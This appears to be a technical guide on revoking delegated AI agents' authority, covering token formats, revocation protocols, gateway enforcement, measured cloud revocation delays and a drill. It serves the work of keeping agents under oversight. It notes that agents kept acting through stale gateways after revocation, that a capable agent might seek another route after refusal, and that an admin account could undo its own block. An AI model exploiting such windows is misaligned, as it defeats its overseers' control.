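When an agent asks the authorization server for a sub-agent's token, the server has a record of it. Some token formats instead let the agent create a narrower token itself. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes one such format. In its example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a signed token for a trip with a $5,000 budget. Atlas then signs a token that lets a flight agent called Skyway hold tickets worth up to $1,500. The airline checks the signatures on both tokens and confirms that the second only narrows the first.

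Atlas can create a token for Skyway without contacting the issuer, but the issuer then has no list of the tokens Atlas has created. If the user revokes Atlas's token, the signatures on Skyway's token remain valid. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" if services validate tokens entirely offline.

Short token lifetimes help, but the delays can add up along a delegation chain. Suppose every token lasts five minutes and the user revokes Atlas's access just after Atlas receives a new one. Atlas could sign a five-minute token for Skyway just before its own expires, and Skyway could do the same for a third agent. The third agent would then keep access for almost 15 minutes after the revocation. The airline can prevent this by also checking the expiry times of the parent tokens, which it can do offline.

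### Checking every parent token on each call

Subramanian and Sengupta also suggest that every token contain a reference to its parent. On each call, the airline would look up Skyway's token, then Atlas's, and refuse the call if either had been revoked. Revoking one token would therefore disable every token derived from it and leave the rest of the chain working.

The delay grows with the length of the chain. The figures below assume that each lookup takes 14 milliseconds, the round trip measured in *Securing the Agent*, and that the service does the lookups one at a time. They also assume that a thousand agents make two calls a second, and that each token has its own server, which is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others.

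| Tokens in the chain | Delay per call | Queries per second | All servers available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 ms | 2,000 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 28 ms | 4,000 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 70 ms | 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 140 ms | 20,000 | 99.0% |

A delay of 140 milliseconds would matter little for an agent that spends several seconds on each step. The 99.0% availability is more worrying, because it means that at least one server is down for about seven hours in a 30-day month. If each token listed all its ancestors, the service could look them up in parallel and wait only for the slowest reply, but it would still make the same number of queries.

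Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra delay is acceptable in most cases, though their proposal contains no measurements. They also mention a cryptographic accumulator, a published value that a service can use to check whether a token is still valid. This avoids walking the chain, but they describe the cryptography as complex to manage.

Parent checks also work for an agent with several sources of authority, as long as each source gives it a separate token. The booking agent could lose the token from Dana's assistant and keep those from her colleagues' agents. As with tasks that share a grant, its software would have to keep the tokens separate, or it might finish Dana's booking with a colleague's token.

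### Revoking one link with VERA

A company could instead work out in advance which agents should lose authority. VERA, the August 2026 preprint by Liu and colleagues, does this for cases where someone withdraws one delegation link (one agent's authorization of another).

Suppose Dana's colleague Omar is organizing the team's travel to the same conference. His agent has also authorized the booking agent, which in turn has authorized a payment agent at an outside company. Dana now withdraws the link between her assistant and the booking agent. Under VERA, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one path of valid links connects it to an original source. Let *G* be the network of links, *e* the withdrawn link and reach(*G*) the set of agents that have such a path. The agents that should lose authority are then:

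*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

These are the agents for which every path used *e*. In this case there are none, because the booking agent and the payment agent still have a path from Omar. Two simpler methods would give different results:

| Situation | Agents that should lose authority | Revoke everything after the link | Revoke only agents the employer manages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's link exists | None | Booking and payment agents, two too many | Booking agent, one too many |
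| Omar's link doesn't exist | Booking and payment agents | Both, correct | Booking agent only, one missed |

If Dana and Omar both withdraw their links, VERA has to evaluate the withdrawals together, as a broker does with simultaneous task cancellations. In randomly generated networks, evaluating such withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

A service can check VERA's result without asking a central server. The organization behind each agent signs the links the agent creates and a complete list of the links it has accepted, so an attacker can't make the booking agent look cut off by leaving out Omar's link. For a network of 2,000 agents, checking a result took about 464 milliseconds, most of it spent verifying signatures. The service runs this check when a revocation arrives, so a long chain doesn't slow down every call.

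Liu and colleagues tested VERA by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The 500 runs produced 2,000 signed delegations. Their verifier accepted all 500 correct results, and rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorized signers and all 260 attempts to leave out a link.

In 320 withdrawals, the affected agent had another source of authority. VERA kept the agent active in all 320, while revoking everything after the withdrawn link kept it active in none. These totals follow from the definitions of the two methods, so they mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The runs were also repeats, so the 320 withdrawals probably represent only 16 distinct ones.

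The error rates of the simpler methods are more informative. Across 1,960 withdrawals, revoking everything after the withdrawn link gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. Revoking only within one organization gave the right result in 49.0%, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organization. Liu and colleagues designed these workflows themselves, so real systems may have different rates. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs contained an agent with more than one parent. Shared agents seem common, although the code alone doesn't show how often each link is used or what authority it carries.

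VERA treats any one source of authority as enough to keep an agent active. If company policy required both Dana and Omar to approve a payment, VERA would wrongly keep the payment agent active after one of them withdrew approval. VERA also doesn't deliver revocations to the services, so an agent can keep calling a service that hasn't received the revocation.

Dana's room may still be confirmed even if the list of active agents is correct. The booking agent is still authorized through Omar, and the message that confirms the room is still in the queue.

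### Cancelling a task is a request

The assistant could try to cancel the job it gave the booking agent. Model Context Protocol has a draft extension for tool calls that take too long to answer immediately. The server returns a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress or cancel the task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, tasks moved into this extension in the July 2026 revision.

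Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires a server to return an empty acknowledgement to a valid `tasks/cancel` request, but not to stop the work. The task's status may remain `working` and later change to `completed` if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request. That is risky during a revocation because the July revision dropped the `tasks/list` method, so a client that has deleted the task's identifier has no standard way to find out which tasks are still running.

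Cancellation works similarly in Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing work between agents. According to pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for an Agent2Agent client library, cancellation may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support it. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for an Agent2Agent service, says that if the agent supports cancellation, developers should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it. A lack of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

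Zhu and Wang consider this kind of cancellation necessary because, past a certain point, a server can't undo an action. But even a status of `cancelled` applies only to the request, so if the booking agent has already queued its message, the worker may still confirm the room.

### A shared agent with two sources of authority

By 18:01 Dana may see that the booking agent has acknowledged the cancellation, the authorization server has revoked the token, and the assistant's process has ended. None of these removes the message from the queue. Zhu and Wang start from a similar case, in which a shared worker has authority from two original authorizations, which they call roots.

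Deleting the booking agent would prevent the midnight confirmation but also stop Omar's work, which is over-revocation. Leaving the agent unchanged would let it finish the work that Dana's root had authorized. The protocol therefore has to treat each job separately. For every job, it records which root or combination of roots would be enough to authorize it, and which the job is actually using. Suppose the booking agent has three jobs, all of which currently use Dana's root:

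| Job | Roots that would be enough | After Dana revokes hers |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's hotel room | Dana's | Must stop |
| A meeting room for the team | Dana's alone or Omar's alone | May continue after switching to Omar's |
| A flight above the price limit | Dana's and Omar's together | Must stop |

The meeting room booking doesn't switch to Omar's authority automatically. The system has to make a new authorization decision under Omar's current root and replace the old root in one indivisible step, without changing or widening the job. If the booking agent has passed part of the job to another agent, that part must be switched separately or in the same step. Without these requirements, relabeling a job would be enough to keep Dana's authority in use.

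Zhu and Wang's protocol then ends the withdrawn authority in five steps:

1. Retire the root. A durable ledger marks the current version of Dana's authorization as retired. It also fixes the list of services and communication channels involved, and of the messages in transit under her authority.
2. Block new authority. The issuer refuses to create, pass on, reactivate or widen any permission based on the retired version.
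3. Place a barrier, which Zhu and Wang call a fence, at each provider to reject later actions under the retired version.
4. Account for messages in transit. Every message must have a recorded outcome.
5. Report whether the withdrawal is finished, unfinished or undetermined.

The barriers can't all take effect at the same moment. Suppose Dana revokes at 18:00:00 and the hotel's barrier is in place at 18:00:04. If a confirmation reaches the hotel at 18:00:02, the booking stands, but the hotel has to issue a receipt that links it to Dana's authorization. The hotel rejects a confirmation that arrives at midnight. Each provider decides by the order of events in its own log, so their clocks don't have to agree.

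The fourth step is needed because work can be in transit between two systems when both report that they have none. For example, the booking agent may have sent a payment request that the payment agent hasn't received yet. Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier and match its sending record to exactly one outcome: the recipient accepted it into a known job, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Counting messages wouldn't be enough, because a duplicate of one message could offset the loss of another.

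In the final report, "finished" means that Dana's retired authorization can't cause any new action at the listed providers, though the booking agent may still be working for Omar. If the protocol finds an open job under Dana's root, the result is "unfinished", even if other evidence is missing. If a provider can neither list its pending work nor block it, and nothing else shows that work remains, the result is "undetermined". Zhu and Wang prove that outside observers can't reliably settle such cases, because a provider with one hidden job can look exactly like a provider with none.

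### What Zhu and Wang tested

Their September 2026 preprint describes 17 test cases, and the program produced the expected outcome in all of them:

| Cases | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cancel the job and do nothing else | The late action went through |
| 1 | Retire the root without a barrier | The late action went through |
| 2 | Retire the root and place a barrier | The barrier rejected the late action |
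| 2 | Restart the system, or use a process with outdated records | The barrier still rejected the late action |
| 1 | Switch the job to a second root | The job continued |
| 1 | Accept two actions before the barrier | Finished, with a receipt for each |
| 2 | Leave a job open or a message in transit | Unfinished |
| 2 | Use a provider that gives no evidence, or leave out a barrier | Undetermined |
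| 4 | Submit conflicting, incomplete or invalid records | The program rejected them |

The first five cases are the most useful because they involve the same kind of late action. In each, the worker had already scheduled the action when the test sent the cancellation. The worker acknowledged the cancellation but attempted the action anyway, and only the barrier prevented it.

A separately written checker examined the records of all 17 runs and agreed with every outcome. Zhu and Wang then gave it 44 altered records, such as one showing a message sent after the root's retirement instead of before. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints so the fingerprints wouldn't reveal the changes, but the checker still rejected all 44.

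The worker ran as a real separate process, but its actions only created harmless local records. Zhu and Wang wrote the protocol, the test cases and the checker. The results therefore show that their software follows its own rules in these cases, but not that a real mail provider or hotel could support the protocol.

### The assumptions behind a "finished" result

The proof that a "finished" result is correct relies on nine assumptions. Among them are that every action passes through a barrier nobody can bypass, every job records the authorization it uses, every message has its own identifier, the ledger survives crashes, and attackers cannot forge signatures. Guaranteeing that the protocol eventually finishes requires two more assumptions, including that every provider eventually responds, because the result never becomes "finished" if even one provider doesn't.

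The list from the first step must also be complete, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. If a known provider can't supply evidence, the protocol reports the gap. But if nobody listed a price-alert webhook that can trigger a booking, the protocol could report "finished" while the webhook still works.

The protocol would cover Dana's whole trip only if the mail, calendar and expenses providers, the hotel and the booking agent's operator all supported it. A company is more likely to achieve this for agents, queues and services that it runs itself. It could start more simply by storing the grant or Mission identifier with each queued job and having the worker check the status of that grant or Mission just before acting, which would have stopped the midnight confirmation.

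### What revocation can't reverse

If the worker has already confirmed the room, revoking access doesn't cancel the booking. Zhu and Wang treat any reversal as a separate action that needs its own authorization. The assistant no longer has that authorization, so Dana must cancel the room herself or approve a new permission that covers only the cancellation. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, though the assistant can follow a mistaken email with an apology.

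Copies of data that an agent has already read also survive revocation. Zhou and Zhang point out that stored information needs separate controls on its use and release. The assistant may have copied a passport number from Dana's mail into its notes and sent it to the booking agent, which passed it to the hotel. Revoking the mail grant deletes none of these copies. Dana would have to ask each holder to delete its copy, and the hotel may need to keep the number for its records.

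If the hotel's reply never arrived, it may be unclear whether there is a booking to cancel. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and counting the purchase against the task's limit until the provider confirms the outcome. Dana should therefore check with the hotel before she lets another agent book a room.

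## How to verify that a revocation has taken effect

When Dana's employer revokes her agents' access, the authorization server confirms it first, but the agents' calls go to other machines. Companies often put gateways in front of their tools, and each gateway may keep its own copy of an agent's permissions. The revocation window stays open until every gateway has stopped relying on its copy. Liu, Yu and Zhang studied what evidence would show that every gateway has stopped in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (October 2026). The paper was written for a conference on distributed AI and is separate from VERA.

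### Six stages of a revocation

The issuer sends its notice to one or more receivers, and each receiver passes it on to the gateways it serves. Liu and colleagues divide this process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The authorization server |
| C1, queued | The sender has saved a signed notice for delivery | The sender's queue |
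| C2, transport acknowledged | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver's reply |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified the notice and stored it | The receiver's database |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every gateway has durably recorded that it must refuse the agent | A receipt from each gateway |
| C5, effect prevented | No forbidden action has gone through during a set period | The mailbox, database or other system that the action would have changed |

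Neither the 204 response of Global Token Revocation nor its optional completion notice covers the gateways.

A revocation is complete when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has enforced it and no forbidden action has gone through:

Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g* in *G*(*e*), both C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

Here *e* is the withdrawn authorization, *G*(*e*) is the set of gateways that might accept it, and *W* is the observation period. C1 to C3 don't appear in the formula because they only show how far the notice has got.

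The evidence for C5 has to come from outside the gateway, since a faulty gateway may also keep a faulty log. The result covers only the gateways, calls and period listed in advance. If Dana's employer forgot to list a gateway, the assistant could still get through it after a result of "complete".

### Why a stored notice proves too little

Liu and colleagues prove that no program can reliably decide whether a revocation is complete if its evidence ends at C3. They compare two cases:

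1. The receiver stores the notice and passes it to all its gateways, which refuse every call.
2. The receiver stores the notice, but its message to one gateway gets lost. That gateway still has the old permission and lets one call through.

The evidence up to C3 is the same in both cases, so the program has to give the same result. If it reports "complete", it is wrong in the second case. If it reports "not complete", it fails to confirm the revocation that worked in the first case. Zhu and Wang use the same reasoning in their proof about hidden jobs.

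A stored notice can be enough to verify a revocation if the system also guarantees enforcement, for example by having a gateway refuse calls when it loses contact with the source of revocations. The *Sovereign Execution Broker* prototype did this in all 1,000 test cases, rejecting requests once its stored revocation data had expired. Token expiry gives a similar guarantee if every gateway checks it, but it takes effect later.

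Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitoring program that combines the receivers' records, the gateways' receipts, their decisions on each call and the observed effects. It reports one of four results: complete within the listed limits, partial enforcement, indeterminate evidence, or violated. A "violated" result is permanent, so if a gateway lets ten calls through before it applies the revocation, its late receipt doesn't change the result.

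Liu and colleagues tested the monitoring program on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that treated C3 as completion wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that waited for every gateway's receipt wrongly passed five, including three in which a forbidden call or effect had occurred. The monitoring program classified all eight correctly. Liu and colleagues chose the cases and the correct answers themselves, so the counts show that these kinds of mistake are possible but don't measure how common they are.

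### The experiment with 16 cloud hosts

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues rented 16 hosts in one Amazon cloud region. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran:

- Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and its database (two hosts)
- two receivers, A and B
- a file service and a database service for the calls to act on
- a program that made the calls
- a controller for the fault

Receiver A served gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B served gateways 5 to 8.

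In the experiment, Liu and colleagues replayed 225 calls from runs of MCPMark, a public benchmark for agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol. They had not kept the calls' original contents, so each replayed call created one file or one database row instead. They could then count these without relying on the gateways.

The experiment had 30 blocks of three phases each. In every phase, Keycloak logged a user out and sent both receivers signed "session revoked" events in the CAEP format. The program then made all 225 calls.

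In the normal phase, both receivers passed the event on. In the fault phase, a firewall rule blocked receiver B's messages to its four gateways and nothing else, so the event still reached B and the calls still reached the tools. In the recovery phase, the controller removed the rule. The totals for the 30 blocks were:

| Phase | Calls | Allowed | Files and rows created | State of receiver B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
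| Normal | 6,750 | 0 | 0 | Event stored, receipts from all four gateways |
| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 | 3,360 | Event stored, no receipts |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 | 0 | Event stored, receipts from all four gateways |

In every fault phase, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect, although B had acknowledged the event with HTTP status 202 and stored it. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second set of 16 hosts and got the same totals. In the recovery phase, B's gateways worked properly once they had the event, so the blocked messages were the cause.

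Liu and colleagues induced the fault and had assigned exactly 112 of the calls to B's gateways, so they could predict the 49.78% figure before the first run. If B had served two of the eight gateways, about a quarter of the calls would have gone through. The experiment shows what happens when a receiver loses contact with its gateways, but the figure is not a failure rate, because the experiment didn't measure how often that happens in practice. Because the setup determined the result, the 60 identical blocks don't count as 60 independent measurements either.

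In a smaller test, one receiver polled for events instead of having them pushed. Its gateway allowed calls until the receiver collected the event, then refused all 225 calls after that. But polling can't repair the fault in the main experiment, because once B has acknowledged a pushed event, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer holds it for collection. Something else has to trigger another attempt, such as an alarm when a gateway's receipt is missing.

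Liu and colleagues also replaced their own code for refusing calls with Open Policy Agent, an independently maintained policy engine. When they cut off the engine that handled file calls, all 112 of those calls went through.

### A live agent under the same fault

The replayed calls were fixed in advance, whereas a real agent reacts to each result. Liu and colleagues therefore ran MCPMark's own agent on ten file and database tasks, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. After the first tool call finished, but before the agent received the result, the test logged the user out and waited for both receivers to verify the event. The agent could then retry, change its plan or stop.

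| | Normal enforcement | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Runs with effects after the revocation | 0 | 16 |
| Effects after the revocation | 0 | 145 |

Agents that were refused access soon gave up, making fewer than two later calls per run on average, compared with about 19 when the fault was present. This test can't rule out that a more capable agent might respond to a refusal by looking for another way in.

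The fault made harm possible but didn't always lead to it. Two agents stopped after their first call, and another two made later calls that changed nothing. The agents were also bad at their tasks, passing the benchmark's check in only four of all 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. The 145 effects therefore show that a live agent can act through an outdated gateway, but they are weak evidence of how much damage a competent one would do.

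### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues also reported results that went against their expectations. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, they compared ten ways of distributing revocations. They had hoped that a pushed notice with an independent repair path would meet all their targets, including a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway. The main alternative was log polling, in which gateways regularly read a signed log of revocations:

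| Gateways whose normal path was blocked | Method | Unauthorized calls per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Log polling | 50.5 | 6.0 |

At 50%, the repair method exceeded the limit. It still allowed about 97% fewer unauthorized calls than log polling, so a company that can handle a few more messages need not reject it. Liu and colleagues chose the limit themselves, and even at 20% the method met it with only about 1% to spare. The simulation used simplified models of the methods, not real products.

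The second hypothesis was that allocating protection by risk, instead of evenly, would reduce harm by at least 30%. On calls from MCPMark runs, the risk-based method did slightly worse on both measures. The difference in the main measure of harm was 0.09, with a 95% interval from -0.28 to 0.53, which is too wide to show that either method is better.

The positive results also have limits. Liu and colleagues tested one version of Keycloak, in which the event feature is still experimental. They wrote the receivers, most of the gateways, and the software that matches a logout to an agent's authorization. Other products may fail at different points in the process.

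### Measured delays at large providers

A company can collect receipts from gateways it runs, but usually not from a large cloud provider's servers, so there it has to measure the delay from outside. Leon (2026) did this for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, he created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes.

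The deleted keys kept working for between 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. An agent making two calls a second could make 2,760 attempts in 23 minutes, although many would fail. According to Google's console, a deleted key can no longer make requests. Customers cannot speed up the revocation or confirm that it has finished.

Some of Google's servers accepted a deleted key while others refused it. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. The rate also varied by region. In one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded in the first minute, compared with 32% from Southeast Asia.

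Google first closed Leon's report without planning a fix, but reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a highest-priority bug, so the delay may have changed since then. Newer Gemini keys stopped working in about a minute and service account keys in about five seconds, so faster revocation is possible at Google's scale.

Permission changes also take time to take effect. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, updated in August 2026, removing someone from a group generally takes longer to propagate than adding them. An administrator who wants to stop an agent quickly should therefore change the access policy directly instead of removing the agent from a group.

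*Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a February 2026 blog post, reports one person's rough tests of disabling an account or denying it access at four providers. The changes took only seconds to take effect, but according to the post, an account with administrator rights could use that time to undo its own block. An agent shouldn't have permission to manage its own access.

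| Change | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes | Leon, ten trials |
| Delete a newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| Change a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | Google Cloud's own estimate |
| Change membership of a group used in a Google Cloud policy | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | Google Cloud's own estimate |
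| Disable an account or deny it access | About 4 seconds at Amazon, 5 at Google, 7 at Alibaba and 14 at Microsoft | *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* |

### A revocation drill

Dana's employer can combine these methods into a drill. The drill needs a test user, a test agent and harmless actions that are easy to count, such as numbered draft expense claims for one cent each.

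1. List every gateway and service that might accept the agent's token. Decide how long the drill will last and how quickly each service must refuse the token.
2. Get a test token for each service, with most of its lifetime left, and note when it expires. Get separate tokens for a control client that should keep its access.
3. Call every gateway with both sets of tokens. This confirms that they work, and it fills any caches. A gateway that has never seen a token has no stored reply, so without this step the result could look too good.
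4. Revoke the test agent's access in the way that staff would during an incident, and record when the issuer commits the revocation.
5. Keep calling every gateway at a steady rate, without renewing the test tokens. Record the first refusal and the last accepted call at each.
6. When the observation period ends, count the test records in the mailbox, calendar and expenses database. Look for any that appeared after the last accepted call.
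7. Check that the control client's calls succeeded throughout.

The first refusal can be misleading if a service has many servers, because some may still accept calls. If 5% of calls still succeed, ten calls in a row will all fail about 60% of the time. The last accepted call is a better measure of when access ended. The hosts' clocks also have to agree. Liu and colleagues kept theirs within 10 milliseconds of one another, but agreement to within a tenth of a second is enough for a drill that measures seconds.

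*Optional Traps*, a November 2026 preprint, shows why a control client is useful. In a test on Google Cloud, an alert from a decoy login caused a gateway to revoke an attacking client's access. The gateway refused that client's valid token within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. Without the legitimate client's requests, the refusal could have meant that the gateway was down. The test was one run with one gateway, so it doesn't show how long a revocation takes to reach several gateways.

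The right control depends on what the drill revokes:

| Revocation | Control that must keep working |
|---|---|
| All of one user's agents | Another test user's agent |
| One agent | The same user's other agent |
| One task | Another task of the same agent |

Suppose the employer sets a limit of 60 seconds, makes two calls a second to each service and gets these invented results:

| Service | First refusal | Last accepted call | Records created after the revocation |
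|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 1 |
| Calendar | 42.5 seconds | 42 seconds | 84 |
| Expenses | 3 seconds | 95 seconds | 62, one of them nine minutes later |

The revocation window is about 95 seconds, which is the figure for the expenses service. That service fails the test, even though it first refused a call after three seconds. The record that appeared nine minutes later probably came from a queued job, so the employer should also make the worker program check the authorization. If a service had accepted every call until the token expired, the revocation would have had no effect on that service.

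The 60-second limit comes from a September proposal for API keys, *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, in which Honea (2026) argues that every leaked credential should be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of being found. His limit therefore includes the time someone needs to report the leak and order the revocation. "Dying" could also describe a key that still works, but the drill needs a definite end point, such as the last accepted call. The older Google keys would have missed the 60-second limit by a wide margin.

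One successful drill isn't enough, since the delays in Leon's ten trials differed by a factor of almost three. Even 30 successes leave some doubt, because if a tenth of revocations failed at random, all 30 drills would still succeed about 4% of the time.

A drill under normal conditions also can't show what happens when delivery fails. In a test environment, the employer could reproduce the fault in Liu and colleagues' paper by blocking revocation messages to one gateway while letting the agent's calls through. The monitoring should then raise an alarm about the missing receipt, and staff should practice shutting that gateway or restoring its connection.

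In a real incident, the employer may not have a copy of the agent's token to test with, but it can still collect receipts from its own gateways. Until they arrive, the options Liu and colleagues suggest include pausing the agent's riskiest calls or checking each one with the issuer. For a deleted Google API key, Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes and watching for successful requests with that key. Refused requests are less informative because Google's usage graph groups those from all deleted keys under one label, so an attacker's requests can look the same as those from a forgotten program using an old key.
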